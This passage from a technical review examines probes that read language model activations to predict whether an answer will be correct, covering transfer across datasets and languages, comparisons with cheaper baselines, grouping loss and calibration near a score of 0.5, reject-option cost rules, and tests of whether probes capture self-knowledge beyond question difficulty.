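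The final test uses questions that played no part in any earlier step. Researchers usually estimate a confidence interval for the result by resampling the test set with replacement and recomputing the AUROC thousands of times. They should resample whole questions, keeping all versions of each question together, because treating the versions as independent makes the interval too narrow.

### Predicting success from the question alone

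Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues carried out the fullest test of probes that read only the question. They used six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, graded one greedy answer per question, and trained each probe on TriviaQA. They then applied it unchanged to five other sets:

- the country in which a given city lies
- the birth year of a notable person
- the country that won a given Olympic gold medal
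- simple sums such as 5 plus 2
- GSM8K, a public set of school word problems that take several steps

They compared the probe with the model's stated confidence and with a text-only classifier. The classifier predicts the same correctness labels from a numerical summary of the question made by a separate OpenAI embedding model, so it can learn which questions a model tends to get wrong without access to that model's internals. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the six models.

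| Test set | Probe | Text-only classifier (linear) | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On TriviaQA itself, reading the activations gave no advantage. The linear text-only classifier beat the probe on five of the six models. A more flexible text-only classifier, built from many small decision trees, beat the probe on all six, by 0.03 to 0.11.

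The probe mostly outperformed the two baselines on unfamiliar questions. For each model, it beat the better baseline by 0.06 to 0.12 on birth years and by 0.07 to 0.22 on cities. Its lead was smaller on medals, where the text-only classifier did better for Qwen 2.5 7B. On simple sums, the probe led clearly for five models, but the stated confidence of Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.913, compared with 0.835 for the probe.

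Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the activations contain a signal of the model's own competence that the wording of the question does not. The transfer results support this, but the fitting method may explain part of the gap. Their probe only subtracts two averages, while the text-only classifiers are more flexible. Flexible classifiers tend to transfer worse whatever their input. The decision trees, the best method on TriviaQA, fell to between 0.52 and 0.62 on birth years. Subtracting averages of the text embeddings would have made a fairer comparison.

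No method predicted success on GSM8K well. More TriviaQA training data did not help, which suggests that the TriviaQA direction is the wrong one for these problems. Training probes on GSM8K itself raised their accuracy from about 0.50 to between 0.65 and 0.67, so the activations contain some useful information. The models had no prompt designed to elicit reasoning and solved only 10.7% to 44.3% of the problems. The result is therefore weak evidence about models that reason at length before they answer, because their success may depend on steps they have not yet taken when the probe reads the activations.

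Some models replied "I don't know" to some questions, although the prompt asked for an answer. The probe gave these questions lower scores than questions the model attempted and got wrong. For Mistral 7B, the correct birth years with the highest scores were those of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. We would expect this from a measure of confidence, but equally from a measure of how famous someone is.

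### Which choices matter on familiar and on new questions

*From Signals to Transfer* varied the components of a probe one at a time, whereas earlier work had mostly changed them together. It covered five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, seven datasets in three formats (short answers, yes/no and multiple choice) and 19 kinds of input. All of its probes used the generated answer as well as the question.

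When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, simple inputs were hard to beat. These included the final-layer vector at the last token, an average of the vectors over all layers and answer tokens, and measures of attention, such as how much the model attends to the prompt compared with the words it has already written.

All of these did worse on a new dataset, and worse still on a new question format. The full activation vectors lost most of their lead. Some much smaller inputs transferred better, including the ten highest token probabilities and a set of three numbers made up of the output's entropy and two measures of how much the vectors differ between layers. This may be because a probe with only a few inputs is less able to learn the quirks of one dataset. The transfer results come from a single run each, with small test sets, so small differences among the 19 inputs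 are not reliable.

A harder test used long texts about people, books, cities and similar subjects. The researchers trained probes on about 7,000 short answers from all seven datasets, then used them to score individual claims in the long texts. For Qwen3 8B, these probes were among the best methods on average. For Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, methods that need no training, such as token entropy, were often as good or better. In several subjects, the probes performed close to chance.

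### Comparing the probe with cheaper signals

A probe needs labelled data and access to the model's activations, so it should beat signals that need less. The medical study by Mishra and colleagues compared a probe with three such signals: P(True), self-consistency (the agreement among three sampled verdicts) and the average entropy of the output tokens. These are the AUROCs for textbook-style questions.

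| Model | Probe | P(True) | Self-consistency | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.733 | 0.707 | 0.602 | 0.660 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.768 | 0.712 | 0.615 | 0.490 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.810 | 0.802 | 0.728 | 0.586 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.808 | 0.821 | 0.740 | 0.598 |

Self-consistency and entropy are weak baselines here because they measure how settled the model's verdict on a supplied answer is, but not whether that verdict is yes or no. When the model firmly and correctly rejects a wrong answer, its entropy is low, and this comparison counts low entropy as a sign that the answer is correct.

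P(True) is a fairer comparison, and on the two larger models it did about as well as the probe. In the other three styles, the probe's averages in this comparison match those from the evaluation that included training questions, so they overstate its performance. On unseen questions, P(True) lost less than the probe when the style changed (0.063 against 0.095). Mishra and colleagues consider speed the probe's remaining advantage, since it needs no generated text. But P(True) needs only the probabilities of the first output token, which come from the same single pass.

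Word count is an even simpler baseline. The language model that rewrote the questions tended to make correct answers longer, and word count alone had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten text. On the original exam answers, its AUROC was 0.52. A probe trained and tested on those original answers averaged 0.653, compared with 0.775 on the rewritten text. The probe evidently uses more than length, but length or other effects of the rewriting may have raised its score on the rewritten text.

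*Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026; a different Mishra) makes a stricter comparison. Its probe predicts whether an irrelevant detail will lower a model's confidence in the right answer to a physics problem. In one problem, the model has to find the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s, and the irrelevant detail is the laboratory's floor area. Qwen2.5 7B correctly answered 36 J whether the floor measured 10, 20, 40 or 80 m², but the probability it gave to that answer fell by almost two thirds between the smallest and largest floor.

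The researchers built 155 such families of four problems and labelled a family "sensitive" if the log-probability of the right answer dropped by at least 0.5 nats. They compared predictors on 135 families, testing only on families left out of training.

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe trained on correctness | 0.766 |
| Probe trained on sensitivity | 0.760 |
| Token entropy, fitted to the same labels | 0.727 |
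| Outputs compared on two versions of the problem | 0.668 |
| Words in the prompt | 0.651 |
| Text of the model's reasoning | 0.599 |
| Language-model judge | 0.480 |

The sensitivity probe looks strong compared with the text-based predictors, but it has no clear lead over entropy. The researchers resampled the 135 families 10,000 times and scored both predictors on the same sample each time. The probe scored 0.033 higher, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141, so the data don't show that either predictor is better. The comparison also slightly favours the probe, because its layer was the best of 28 on these same families.

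Results on other measures were mixed. The probe had the better Brier score (0.204 against 0.214), while entropy had the lower calibration error and missed fewer sensitive families at a fixed rate of false alarms. Mishra and colleagues recommend this kind of fitted, paired comparison as the default for physics probes and other probes. Fitting the entropy baseline matters because the probe has been trained on the task, while a raw entropy value has not been adjusted to it.

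Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how much of a probe's signal the model's output already contains. The probes predict the loss on each next token, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that followed. Carmichael first correlated the ranking of tokens by probe score with their ranking by loss. He then removed the parts of both rankings explained by the model's highest token probability and the length of the activation vector, and correlated what remained.

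In the smallest GPT-2 model, the correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289. It fell further, to 0.140, when Carmichael also controlled for a small network that predicts the loss from the final layer. Across 14 models, the first set of controls removed 60.3% of the correlation on average. In Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, a correlation of about 0.09 remained, below the 0.15 that Carmichael treats as the limit of detection. Token loss depends directly on token probabilities, so some overlap with confidence is inevitable. The overlap may be smaller for the correctness of whole answers.

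What remains may still be of little practical use. Carmichael flagged the 20% of tokens that the probe rated worst and, separately, the 20% with the lowest confidence, and counted a token as an error if its loss was above the median. In GPT-2, the errors that the probe caught and confidence missed made up 14.9% of all errors. Flagging 20% of tokens at random instead of using the probe would have given 13.0%, because confidence catches about 35% of the errors and a random fifth of the other 65% is 13%. The gain from the probe is therefore 1.9 percentage points. The same kind of probe caught similar shares of errors on question-answering tasks, but those results have no random baseline, so they do not show that the probe added anything.

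### Transfer between datasets and languages

Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, conclude that models learn several types of uncertainty. They trained linear probes on 16 datasets covering facts, common sense, science, mathematics and code. If a model had one general signal of uncertainty, these probes should have found roughly the same direction. Most pairs of directions were almost at right angles, and a probe trained on one dataset often did little better than chance on another. However, probes transferred well among three sets of mathematics problems and among several sets of factual questions.

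A large angle between the probe directions fitted on two datasets is, alone, weak evidence that the true directions differ. Each fitted direction contains noise, and independent noise vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles to each other. Suppose two datasets share the same true vector, and each fitted vector adds independent noise three times as long. The cosine between the fitted vectors would be about 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1.

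Poor transfer is better evidence of separate types of uncertainty, but Cohen and colleagues measured it by accuracy, which depends on the cutoff as well as the ranking. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' TriviaQA probe for Ministral 8B, for example, ranked the city questions well, with an AUROC of 0.840, but its accuracy with the TriviaQA cutoff was 0.500. Some apparently separate types of uncertainty may therefore share a ranking and differ only in the cutoff. GSM8K is a clearer case of a separate direction because the ranking itself failed there. Training on several datasets together would be a sensible remedy in either case, and Cho and colleagues found that it helped.

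The medical study by Mishra and colleagues tried to separate the effects of different changes in the data. A change of medical specialty lowered AUROC by 0.03, and a change of style lowered it by about 0.10. Moving to other medical exams lowered it by 0.12 on one and 0.21 on another, MedMCQA. Rewriting the MedMCQA questions, but not the answers, in the style of the training questions barely changed AUROC (0.559 against 0.561). It rose to 0.727 when the language model that had produced the training data rewrote the answers as well.

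The researchers suspect that the larger drop comes from the way each exam's writers devise wrong answers. A simpler possible explanation for the jump to 0.727 is that the probe had partly learned how the rewriting model words right and wrong answers. On the other exam it scored about 0.65, no worse than the probe trained and tested on original answers, so the loss of 0.12 there may have little to do with the change of exam.

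Changing the language is a cleaner test because the questions stay the same. Kyriakou and colleagues compared probes trained on French with probes trained on each target language. For Qwen3 8B on MKQA, with activations read after the answer, the French probe had an AUROC of 0.82 in Spanish, only 0.01 below the Spanish-trained probe. It trailed the Polish-trained probe by 0.09 in Polish and the English-trained probe by 0.08 in English. With activations read before the answer, it matched the English-trained probe and slightly beat the Russian-trained one. These results would be hard to explain if every language had its own unrelated signal.

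Ranking generally worsened as the languages became less similar, but calibration did not follow this pattern. Kyriakou and colleagues attribute this to differences in how often the model is right. Qwen3 8B answered 18% of the MKQA questions correctly in French, 26% in English and 12% in Japanese. If only this share changed, and the activations for right and wrong answers kept their distributions, the odds of a correct answer would shift by a constant factor, about 1.6 from French to English and 0.62 from French to Japanese. A question that a calibrated French probe scored at 0.5 would then have a 62% chance of a correct answer in English and 38% in Japanese.

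## Why scores near 0.5 are the hard region

When a well-calibrated probe outputs 0.5, the model will get about half of such questions right, so the score gives the user little basis for deciding whether to trust an answer. Some of this difficulty is arithmetic and would limit any probe. The rest arises because several quite different situations can produce the same score.

### What the arithmetic implies

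Let p be the model's true success rate on a question. A single sampled answer is right with probability p, so its label (1 or 0) has variance p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.0475 when p is 0.95. Even someone who knows p exactly can predict whether the next answer will be right with probability at most max(p, 1 − p), by always predicting the more likely outcome. That is 95% when p is 0.95 but 50% when p is 0.5, which is no better than guessing at random.

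The same variance makes training labels unreliable. At p = 0.5, a single sampled answer is equally likely to be labeled right or wrong. Even the average of ten samples has a standard error of 0.16, compared with 0.07 at p = 0.95. About a third of questions with a true rate of exactly 0.5 will have fewer than four or more than six right answers in ten, so they will appear to fall outside the band from 0.4 to 0.6. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 100 samples per question.

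An error in the probe's logit (its total before the sigmoid) also shifts the score most near 0.5, where the sigmoid's slope, p(1 − p), is steepest. If the logit is too high by 0.4, a score that should be 0.50 becomes 0.60, while one that should be 0.95 becomes only 0.97.

That comparison exaggerates the problem, because logits estimated from labels have the smallest errors near 0.5, where both outcomes are common. With n labels from questions that share one success rate p, the standard error of the logit is 1/√(n p(1 − p)). For n = 100, this is 0.20 at p = 0.5 and 0.46 at p = 0.95. After the sigmoid, these become errors of 0.05 and 0.02 in the score. The score error is therefore about twice as large at 0.5 as at 0.95, rather than five times as large.

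Activations may also be harder to read when a model's answers vary. In *Response Uncertainty and Probe Modeling*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked six models for facts such as the year a historical figure died, typically 20 times each. They sorted the items by how much the answers varied, then trained a separate linear probe on each section of the sorted list to predict the true date or place. The probes fitted worse where the answers varied more, with rank correlations between variation and fit mostly stronger than −0.7.

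The labels were recorded facts, not the model's answers, so noisy labels cannot explain this result. The obscurity of the facts might explain it. If a model never learned when someone died, its answers will vary and its activations will not contain the date. This could even help a probe for correctness, which only has to detect that the date is missing.

### Four causes of a score near 0.5

At least four situations can lead a probe to output 0.5:

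- The model's success rate on the question really is about 0.5. The Kazakhstan question, with six right answers out of ten, comes close.
- The model almost always gets some questions right and others wrong, and the probe cannot tell them apart.
- The input is unlike the probe's training data, so there is little evidence behind the score.
- The question is ambiguous. Asked who won the Wimbledon singles title in 2019, a model may answer Novak Djokovic (the men's champion) half the time and Simona Halep (the women's champion) the other half, while the answer key accepts only one of them.

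A score near 0.5 clearly reflects uncertainty in the model's own behaviour only when the model's true success rate is near 0.5. When the probe fails to separate sure successes from sure failures, the model's behaviour is settled and the uncertainty is in the probe's prediction. In the Wimbledon case the model's answers do vary, but it may have both facts stored, and checking this requires tests that change the question.

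*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) draws a related distinction, between "ambiguity rejection" and "novelty rejection", for classifiers that may decline to make a prediction. Ambiguity, which here has nothing to do with wording, means that right and wrong cases overlap in the data the classifier receives, or that the classifier is too simple to draw the boundary between them. More training data of the same kind fixes neither problem. Novelty means that the input differs too much from the training examples, which suitable new examples could fix.

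However, novel inputs do not reliably score near 0.5. A linear probe computes w·h + b for any vector it receives, and an unfamiliar vector can easily give a total far from zero, and so a score far from 0.5. A score of 0.95 therefore does not show that the input was familiar. For example, Kadavath and colleagues' trivia-trained classifier gave low scores to nearly all the LAMBADA passages, including many that the model completed correctly.

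### Two groups that a calibrated probe cannot tell apart

Suppose a probe gives a score of 0.5 to 200 questions, split into two groups of 100. In group A, the model's success rate is 0.5 on every question. In group B, it is 0.95 on half the questions and 0.05 on the other half. The model gets about half the answers right in each group, so the probe is calibrated on both. Someone who knew the success rate for each question could predict whether the model would answer correctly with 50% accuracy on group A and 95% accuracy on group B.

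With one answer per question, the two groups look the same, with about 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones in each. Two answers per question are enough to tell the groups apart, because both answers get the same grade half the time in group A and 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²) in group B. With ten answers per question, at least nine get the same grade on 2% of the questions in group A and 91% of those in group B.

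Real sets of questions are rarely so clear-cut, so it helps to estimate how much the true success rates vary. Let r be the share of right answers among K samples for one question. The variance of r across questions has two parts, the real differences between questions and the sampling noise. The average of r(1 − r)/(K − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the noise, which can then be subtracted. With ten samples per question, the expected values are:

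| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of observed shares | 0.0250 | 0.2073 |
| Sampling noise | 0.0250 | 0.0048 |
| Variance of true success rates | 0 | 0.2025 |

Without the subtraction, the success rates in group A would seem to have a standard deviation of 0.16, although they are all identical.

The Gemma 3 4B results described earlier suggest that trivia questions are often more like group B, since only 15.4% of the questions had both right and wrong answers in ten samples. If a probe scored 30% of those questions between 0.4 and 0.6, the model must have gotten nearly half of the questions in that band right every time or wrong every time. "The model is unsure" would be a poor description of their scores.

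### Grouping loss

The difference between the two groups is called grouping loss. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) illustrate it in *Beyond Calibration* with a calibrated classifier that gives a set of people a 0.6 probability of cancer. If half of them are certain to have it and the other half have a 20% chance, 0.6 is the correct average but the wrong probability for every person in the set.

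They use a decomposition that Kull and Flach published in 2015. Let S be the probe's score, Y the outcome (1 or 0), Q the true chance of a correct answer for the individual input, and C the average of Q over all inputs with the same score. For the Brier score,

E(S − Y)² = E(S − C)² + E(C − Q)² + E[Q(1 − Q)].

The terms on the right are the calibration loss, the grouping loss and the irreducible loss. The probe that outputs 0.5 for every question gets the same Brier score on both groups, but for different reasons.

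| | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Group B | 0 | 0.2025 | 0.0475 | 0.25 |

For a calibrated probe, the grouping loss among inputs with score s is the variance of their true chances, which can't exceed s(1 − s). That limit is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 and 0.0475 at 0.95. Inputs that score 0.5 can therefore differ much more in their true chances than inputs that score 0.95, since any mixture that averages one half is possible.

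Recalibration can't recover the differences lost when several questions all score 0.5, because Platt scaling and isotonic regression give them all the same new score.

When there is only one label per input, Q is unknown, but Perez-Lebel and colleagues show how to estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. They fit a decision tree to half of the inputs in one score bin, which splits the bin into regions according to the network's internal activations. On the other half, they compute the share of positive outcomes in each region and measure how much those shares vary. They then subtract the variation from sampling noise, using the same kind of correction as above, and the variation from small score differences within the bin. The result is a lower bound because inputs within a region may still differ in Q. If a tree divided group B into halves with 70% and 30% right answers, the estimate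 would be 0.04, a fifth of the true grouping loss.

Most of the 15 image classifiers tested showed substantial grouping loss on paintings, toys, tattoos and other unusual renditions of objects, even after recalibration, but little or none on ordinary photographs. The one language network tested, which judged whether a question belonged to a given topic, had grouping loss on topics absent from its training but none detectable on topics it had been trained on. This suggests that questions a probe scores at 0.5 are more likely to differ in their success rates when they are of a new kind.

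The size of the grouping loss depends on whether the input is taken to be the question or only the activations. Suppose the activations at the probe's layer are identical for the sure successes and sure failures in group B. The true chance is 0.95 or 0.05 given the question, but 0.5 given only those activations. No probe of any kind at that layer could then do better than giving them all a score of 0.5. A decision tree fitted to the activations therefore indicates how much a better probe could gain from the same activations, while repeated answers to the same question show how much any method could gain.

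Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, found similar differences in generated answers. They asked Mistral 7B for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and measured its confidence by the agreement among repeated answers. Overall, the confidence was close to the share of right answers. It was also satisfactory for questions about American and French people, but far off for nearly all Indian and Chinese people.

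Even so, the estimated grouping loss for these birth dates was only about 2% of the Brier score. It never exceeded 8% across the 12 tested combinations of model, confidence method and question type, compared with 81% in group B. The estimates are lower bounds and average over all scores, and none of the confidence values came from a probe. They show that confidence values can be well calibrated overall but seriously wrong for some groups, but they don't measure how large such errors are among a probe's scores near 0.5.

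### Scoring a probe inside the band

An obvious way to test a probe on borderline inputs is to compute its AUROC on those inputs alone. The result will almost always look bad. Suppose the true success rates are spread evenly from 0.5 − d to 0.5 + d. The right answers then come slightly more often from questions near the top of the range, and the wrong answers slightly more often from those near the bottom. Even a probe that knows every success rate exactly has an AUROC of only

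0.5 + 2d/3.

For the band from 0.4 to 0.6, d is 0.1 and the AUROC is 0.57. If the rates covered the whole range from 0 to 1, it would be 0.83. The best possible scores for several sets of questions, each with an average success rate of 0.5, are:

| True success rates | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 (group A) | 50% | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| Evenly spread from 0.4 to 0.6 | 55% | 0.57 | 0.247 |
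| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 75% | 0.83 | 0.167 |
| Half 0.05, half 0.95 (group B) | 95% | 0.95 | 0.048 |

A low AUROC inside the band is therefore not enough to show that the probe is at fault, because if the success rates really lie between 0.4 and 0.6, there is almost no difference between inputs for a probe to detect.

Researchers usually choose the questions in this band by the probe's own scores, because they don't know the true success rates. If those scores are calibrated and evenly spread from 0.4 to 0.6, the expected AUROC is again 0.57, even if every true success rate is close to 0 or 1. This is because calibration determines the share of right answers at each score, and those shares determine the AUROC. An AUROC of 0.57 therefore doesn't show how well a better method could do on the same questions.

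To find that out, a researcher can draw several new answers to each question in the band, estimate the variance of the true success rates as above, and subtract it from the Brier score of a constant prediction. If the average success rate is 0.5, the constant scores 0.25, so with an estimated variance of 0.10 a perfect predictor would score 0.15. A second method can then be compared with both scores on the same questions. The answers should be new because, if the researcher picked questions for having about half of their first ten answers right, reusing those answers would make the success rates seem closer to 0.5 than they are.

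Small test sets make the comparison harder still. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers and n labels in total, the AUROC of a useless probe has a standard error of about 0.58/√n. For an AUROC of 0.57 to be two standard errors above chance, the band must contain about 300 labels. A test set of 1,000 questions may not have that many borderline questions.

### Why the cutoff need not be 0.5

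A score that is hard to estimate need not lead to a hard decision. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, studied pattern-recognition systems that can reject a case and pass it on, for example to a human inspector. The best rule is to choose the most probable class, but to reject the case if that class has a probability below 1 − t, where

t = (cost of rejecting − cost of being right) / (cost of an error − cost of being right).

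If a correct decision has a loss of 0, an error has a loss of 10 and a rejection has a loss of 2, then the rejection threshold t is 0.2, and the system should reject any case whose most likely class has a probability below 0.8. With two classes, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the system never rejects anything when t is above 0.5.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the two-class rule in terms of a single probability p. The classifier declines to decide when p lies between t and 1 − t, so for t = 0.2 it declines between 0.2 and 0.8. The rule doesn't require an exact value of p. For example, 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both are above 0.8.

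The range is centred on 0.5 only because Chow assumed that all errors are equally bad. Errors are rarely equally bad when a system uses a probe to decide what to do with a model's answer. Showing a wrong answer, for example, may be much worse than withholding a right one. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives a rule for unequal losses, which is to choose the decision with the lowest expected loss, or to decline if that loss is higher than the loss from declining.

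Suppose the penalty is 10 for showing a wrong answer, 4 for withholding a right one and 1 for sending any answer to a human checker. If the score p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected penalties are 10(1 − p) for showing it, 4p for withholding it and 1 for checking it. The system should show answers that score above 0.9, withhold those below 0.25 and send the rest to the checker. An answer that scores 0.6 when it should score 0.5 still goes to the checker, but one that scores 0.92 when it should score 0.88 is shown to the user unchecked.

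The same costs can be used to measure grouping loss. If every question in both groups has a score of 0.5, the system makes 200 checks at a cost of 1 each. Knowing the exact success rates would not reduce the cost in group A. In group B, the system would show the answers with a success rate of 0.95, at an expected cost of 0.5 each, and withhold the others, at 0.2 each. The average cost in group B would fall from 1 to 0.35.

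All these rules assume that p is the true probability. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that nobody has exact probabilities in practice. It describes picking the two cutoffs by minimising the total cost along the ROC curve instead, and cites studies in which this did better than Chow's rule on real datasets. For a probe, recalibrating on suitable questions serves much the same purpose. If the scores are calibrated, Chow's approach gives the best possible decisions from the score alone, although it can't recover the savings in group B.

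### Verdicts that change with rounding

Even rounding errors can change a probe's classification when its score is near the cutoff. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the sum of many numbers depends slightly on the order in which they are added. That order can change with the batch size, the number of inputs the hardware processes together. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured this effect in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B, using batches of 4, 8 and 16 inputs and the number formats float32, float16 and bfloat16, listed from most to least precise.

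The 768 probes in the study classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not; they did not predict correctness. Khatri ran the final-layer probes on two sets of activations for the same inputs and counted how many individual classifications changed. The table gives the percentage that changed for probes that read the last prompt token or the 20th generated token.

| Difference between the runs | Prompt | 20th token, all inputs | 20th token, same text | 20th token, different text |
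|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, float32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Batch size, float16 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.04 | 15.8 |
| Batch size, bfloat16 | 0.14 | 3.63 | 0.28 | 13.2 |
| Float32 against bfloat16 | 0.12 | 4.37 | 0.24 | 12.9 |

Averaged over all the comparisons, 0.08% of verdicts changed at the prompt, 0.87% at the fifth generated token, 1.64% at the tenth and 2.76% at the 20th. Most of the increase came from changes in the generated text. When two candidates for the next token are nearly equal, a rounding error can change which one the model picks. The text then continues differently, and the probe receives a different input. When the tokens matched in both runs, only 0.12% to 0.15% of verdicts changed at each generated position.

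Most of these changes did not show up in overall accuracy, which moved by only 0.31 percentage points on average at the 20th token, because about as many verdicts changed in one direction as in the other. The AUROC barely moved. Khatri concludes that the perturbation affects the few inputs within rounding distance of the boundary and leaves the ranking of the others intact. This is almost inevitable for identical text, since a tiny change can only reverse a score that was already close to the cutoff. Different text can shift a score much further, so it can also reverse scores that did not start near 0.5.

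Rounding would probably change a correctness probe's verdicts more often than it changed those of the probes in this study. At the prompt, those probes were right about 86% of the time on film reviews and 97% to 99% of the time on spam, so few inputs can have been close to the cutoff. If ten times as many inputs were close to it, bfloat16 rounding would change roughly ten times as many verdicts at the prompt, but that would still be only about 1% of them. Rounding there adds little error compared with the standard error of 0.16 from ten sampled answers.

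The effect on labels may matter more, because greedy answers are supposed to be the same every time. With bfloat16, changing the batch size altered the first generated token for 2.1% of inputs, and by the 20th token the two runs had different tokens for 25%. Many of these differences will only affect the wording, but when a right and a wrong answer are almost equally probable, the batch size may determine which of them becomes the label. With float32, changing the batch size altered none of the logged tokens and none of the 201,960 verdicts in these tests.

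### Reporting the probe's own ignorance

An ordinary probe outputs the same 0.5 whether its training data contained many similar inputs with mixed labels or none at all. *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku et al., 2023) introduces a probe that reports the two cases separately. In the paper's example, about 60% of people say that an olive is a fruit, and asking more people would not resolve the disagreement. Someone who has seen a single olive, in a martini glass, and heard it called a "blicket" may also be 60% sure that an olive on a tree is a blicket, but this uncertainty comes from having seen too few examples.

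Their method replaces the single weight vector w with a probability distribution over many possible linear classifiers. It uses a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which similar inputs get similar values. For activations a, each classifier gives its own probability g(a) of a positive label, and the probe reports three quantities:

- the judged probability, which is the average of g(a)
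- "episteme", the negative entropy of the distribution of g(a), which is high when the plausible classifiers agree
- "alea", the average of −g ln g − (1 − g) ln(1 − g), which is high when the label itself seems to be random

A simplified example without the Gaussian process shows how these quantities behave. Suppose the probe starts with a uniform prior over g between 0 and 1. The judged probability is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.29, and episteme is 0. The probe is then trained on one positive and one negative example with the same activations, each counted as five observations, as in the experiments. The judged probability is still 0.5, but the standard deviation falls to 0.14 and episteme rises to 0.56. Alea rises from 0.50 to 0.65, close to its maximum of 0.69. In the full method, examples with similar activations also have an effect, which weakens as the similarity falls.

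In their experiments, Wang and colleagues started with a distribution that put most of the probability near 0 and 1. A distribution concentrated in two places has low entropy, so episteme can be high before the probe is given any data. To detect unfamiliar inputs, they instead used the variance of the underlying function, which they found less sensitive to the choice of starting distribution.

The new probes were tested on image models, not language models. When labels were assigned to positive examples by coin toss, the probes gave probabilities near 0.5, as they should. The comparison method, 100 ordinary linear probes trained on resampled data, gave extreme probabilities after eight or more examples. The new probes also recognised unfamiliar inputs about as well as the best specialised methods, but this test was easy because the inputs were images of random noise, which differ from the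 training data far more than a new kind of question would.

The olive results were mixed. For "fruit", the probe gave a judged probability of 57% and an episteme of 2.3, in line with human opinion. For "blicket", episteme was much lower, at 0.49, but the judged probability was 91%. That high probability fits poorly with the researchers' view that a rational probe should not give extreme probabilities when it has little information.

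For a correctness probe, this method could help identify inputs that are unlike the training data. It would not separate group A from group B if the sure successes and sure failures had similar activations. With plenty of training examples from both groups, the probe would report a judged probability of 0.5, high episteme and high alea for each. That report would be correct given only the activations, but it would take repeated answers to show that the model's behaviour in group B is almost entirely predictable.

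## Testing whether the probe reads more than the difficulty of the question

Before a model writes the first word of its answer, its activations depend only on the question and the model's weights. The same is true of its greedy answer, and so of whether that answer is right. The activations therefore contain no information that someone with the question, the weights and enough computing power couldn't work out.

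A useful test compares the probe with a predictor that has the text of the question and the model's results on other questions, but not the model's activations. If the probe is no better at predicting whether the model will answer correctly, its score is no evidence of self-knowledge. If the probe is better, the activations contain information that the other predictor failed to recover. The result depends on which predictor is used, since a probe that outperforms a word count may still do worse than a large language model that reads the same question.

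An outside observer can learn more than how difficult a question is in general. If the model's past results show that it is weak on history, for example, the observer can lower the estimated chance of a correct answer for every history question. That estimate is specific to the model, but it doesn't rely on information that only the model has. Such private information would concern how the model handles the particular question, such as whether it ever learned the fact.

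### The case for each view

The best argument for self-knowledge is that the wording of a question doesn't show what the model learned in training. Whether a model has learned a minor composer's year of birth, for example, depends on which documents it was trained on. The model looks up the fact while it processes the question, and if the lookup has finished by the last token, the activations there could show whether it succeeded. This would explain why Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probe, which was trained on trivia questions, beat text-only classifiers on most unfamiliar sets of questions.

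The best argument that the probe reads only difficulty is that models train on much the same text, so they tend to learn the same famous facts and miss the same obscure ones. A reader who can judge how well known the composer is can usually predict whether any of these models will answer correctly. Fitting a probe favours whatever predicts the labels, and difficulty predicts them for most questions. On TriviaQA, text-only classifiers mostly did better than that same probe.

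Both views can be partly right. Experiments need to measure how much the probe adds to a good outside reader's prediction.

### How much the wording gives away

In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) trained a classifier to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer a question correctly. The classifier's input was an embedding of the question from sBERT, a text-embedding model with only 22.7 million parameters. sBERT is too small to store many facts and has no access to Llama's activations, but the classifier's AUROC still ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six sets of questions.

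Seo and colleagues trace much of this to simple patterns. Llama does better on some subjects than others, and questions with two options are easier to guess. Incomplete answer keys add another pattern. If a key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, other correct answers count as wrong, and a classifier can learn to predict failure on that kind of question.

The researchers used different subjects in the training and test sets to remove some of these patterns. For Mintaka, they also dropped the two-option questions. The table compares sBERT with a probe, here a small neural network that takes Llama's activations as input.

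| Question set | Text only | Probe | Text only, patterns removed | Probe, patterns removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel (short facts) | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Mintaka (short facts) | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Explain (long answers) | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

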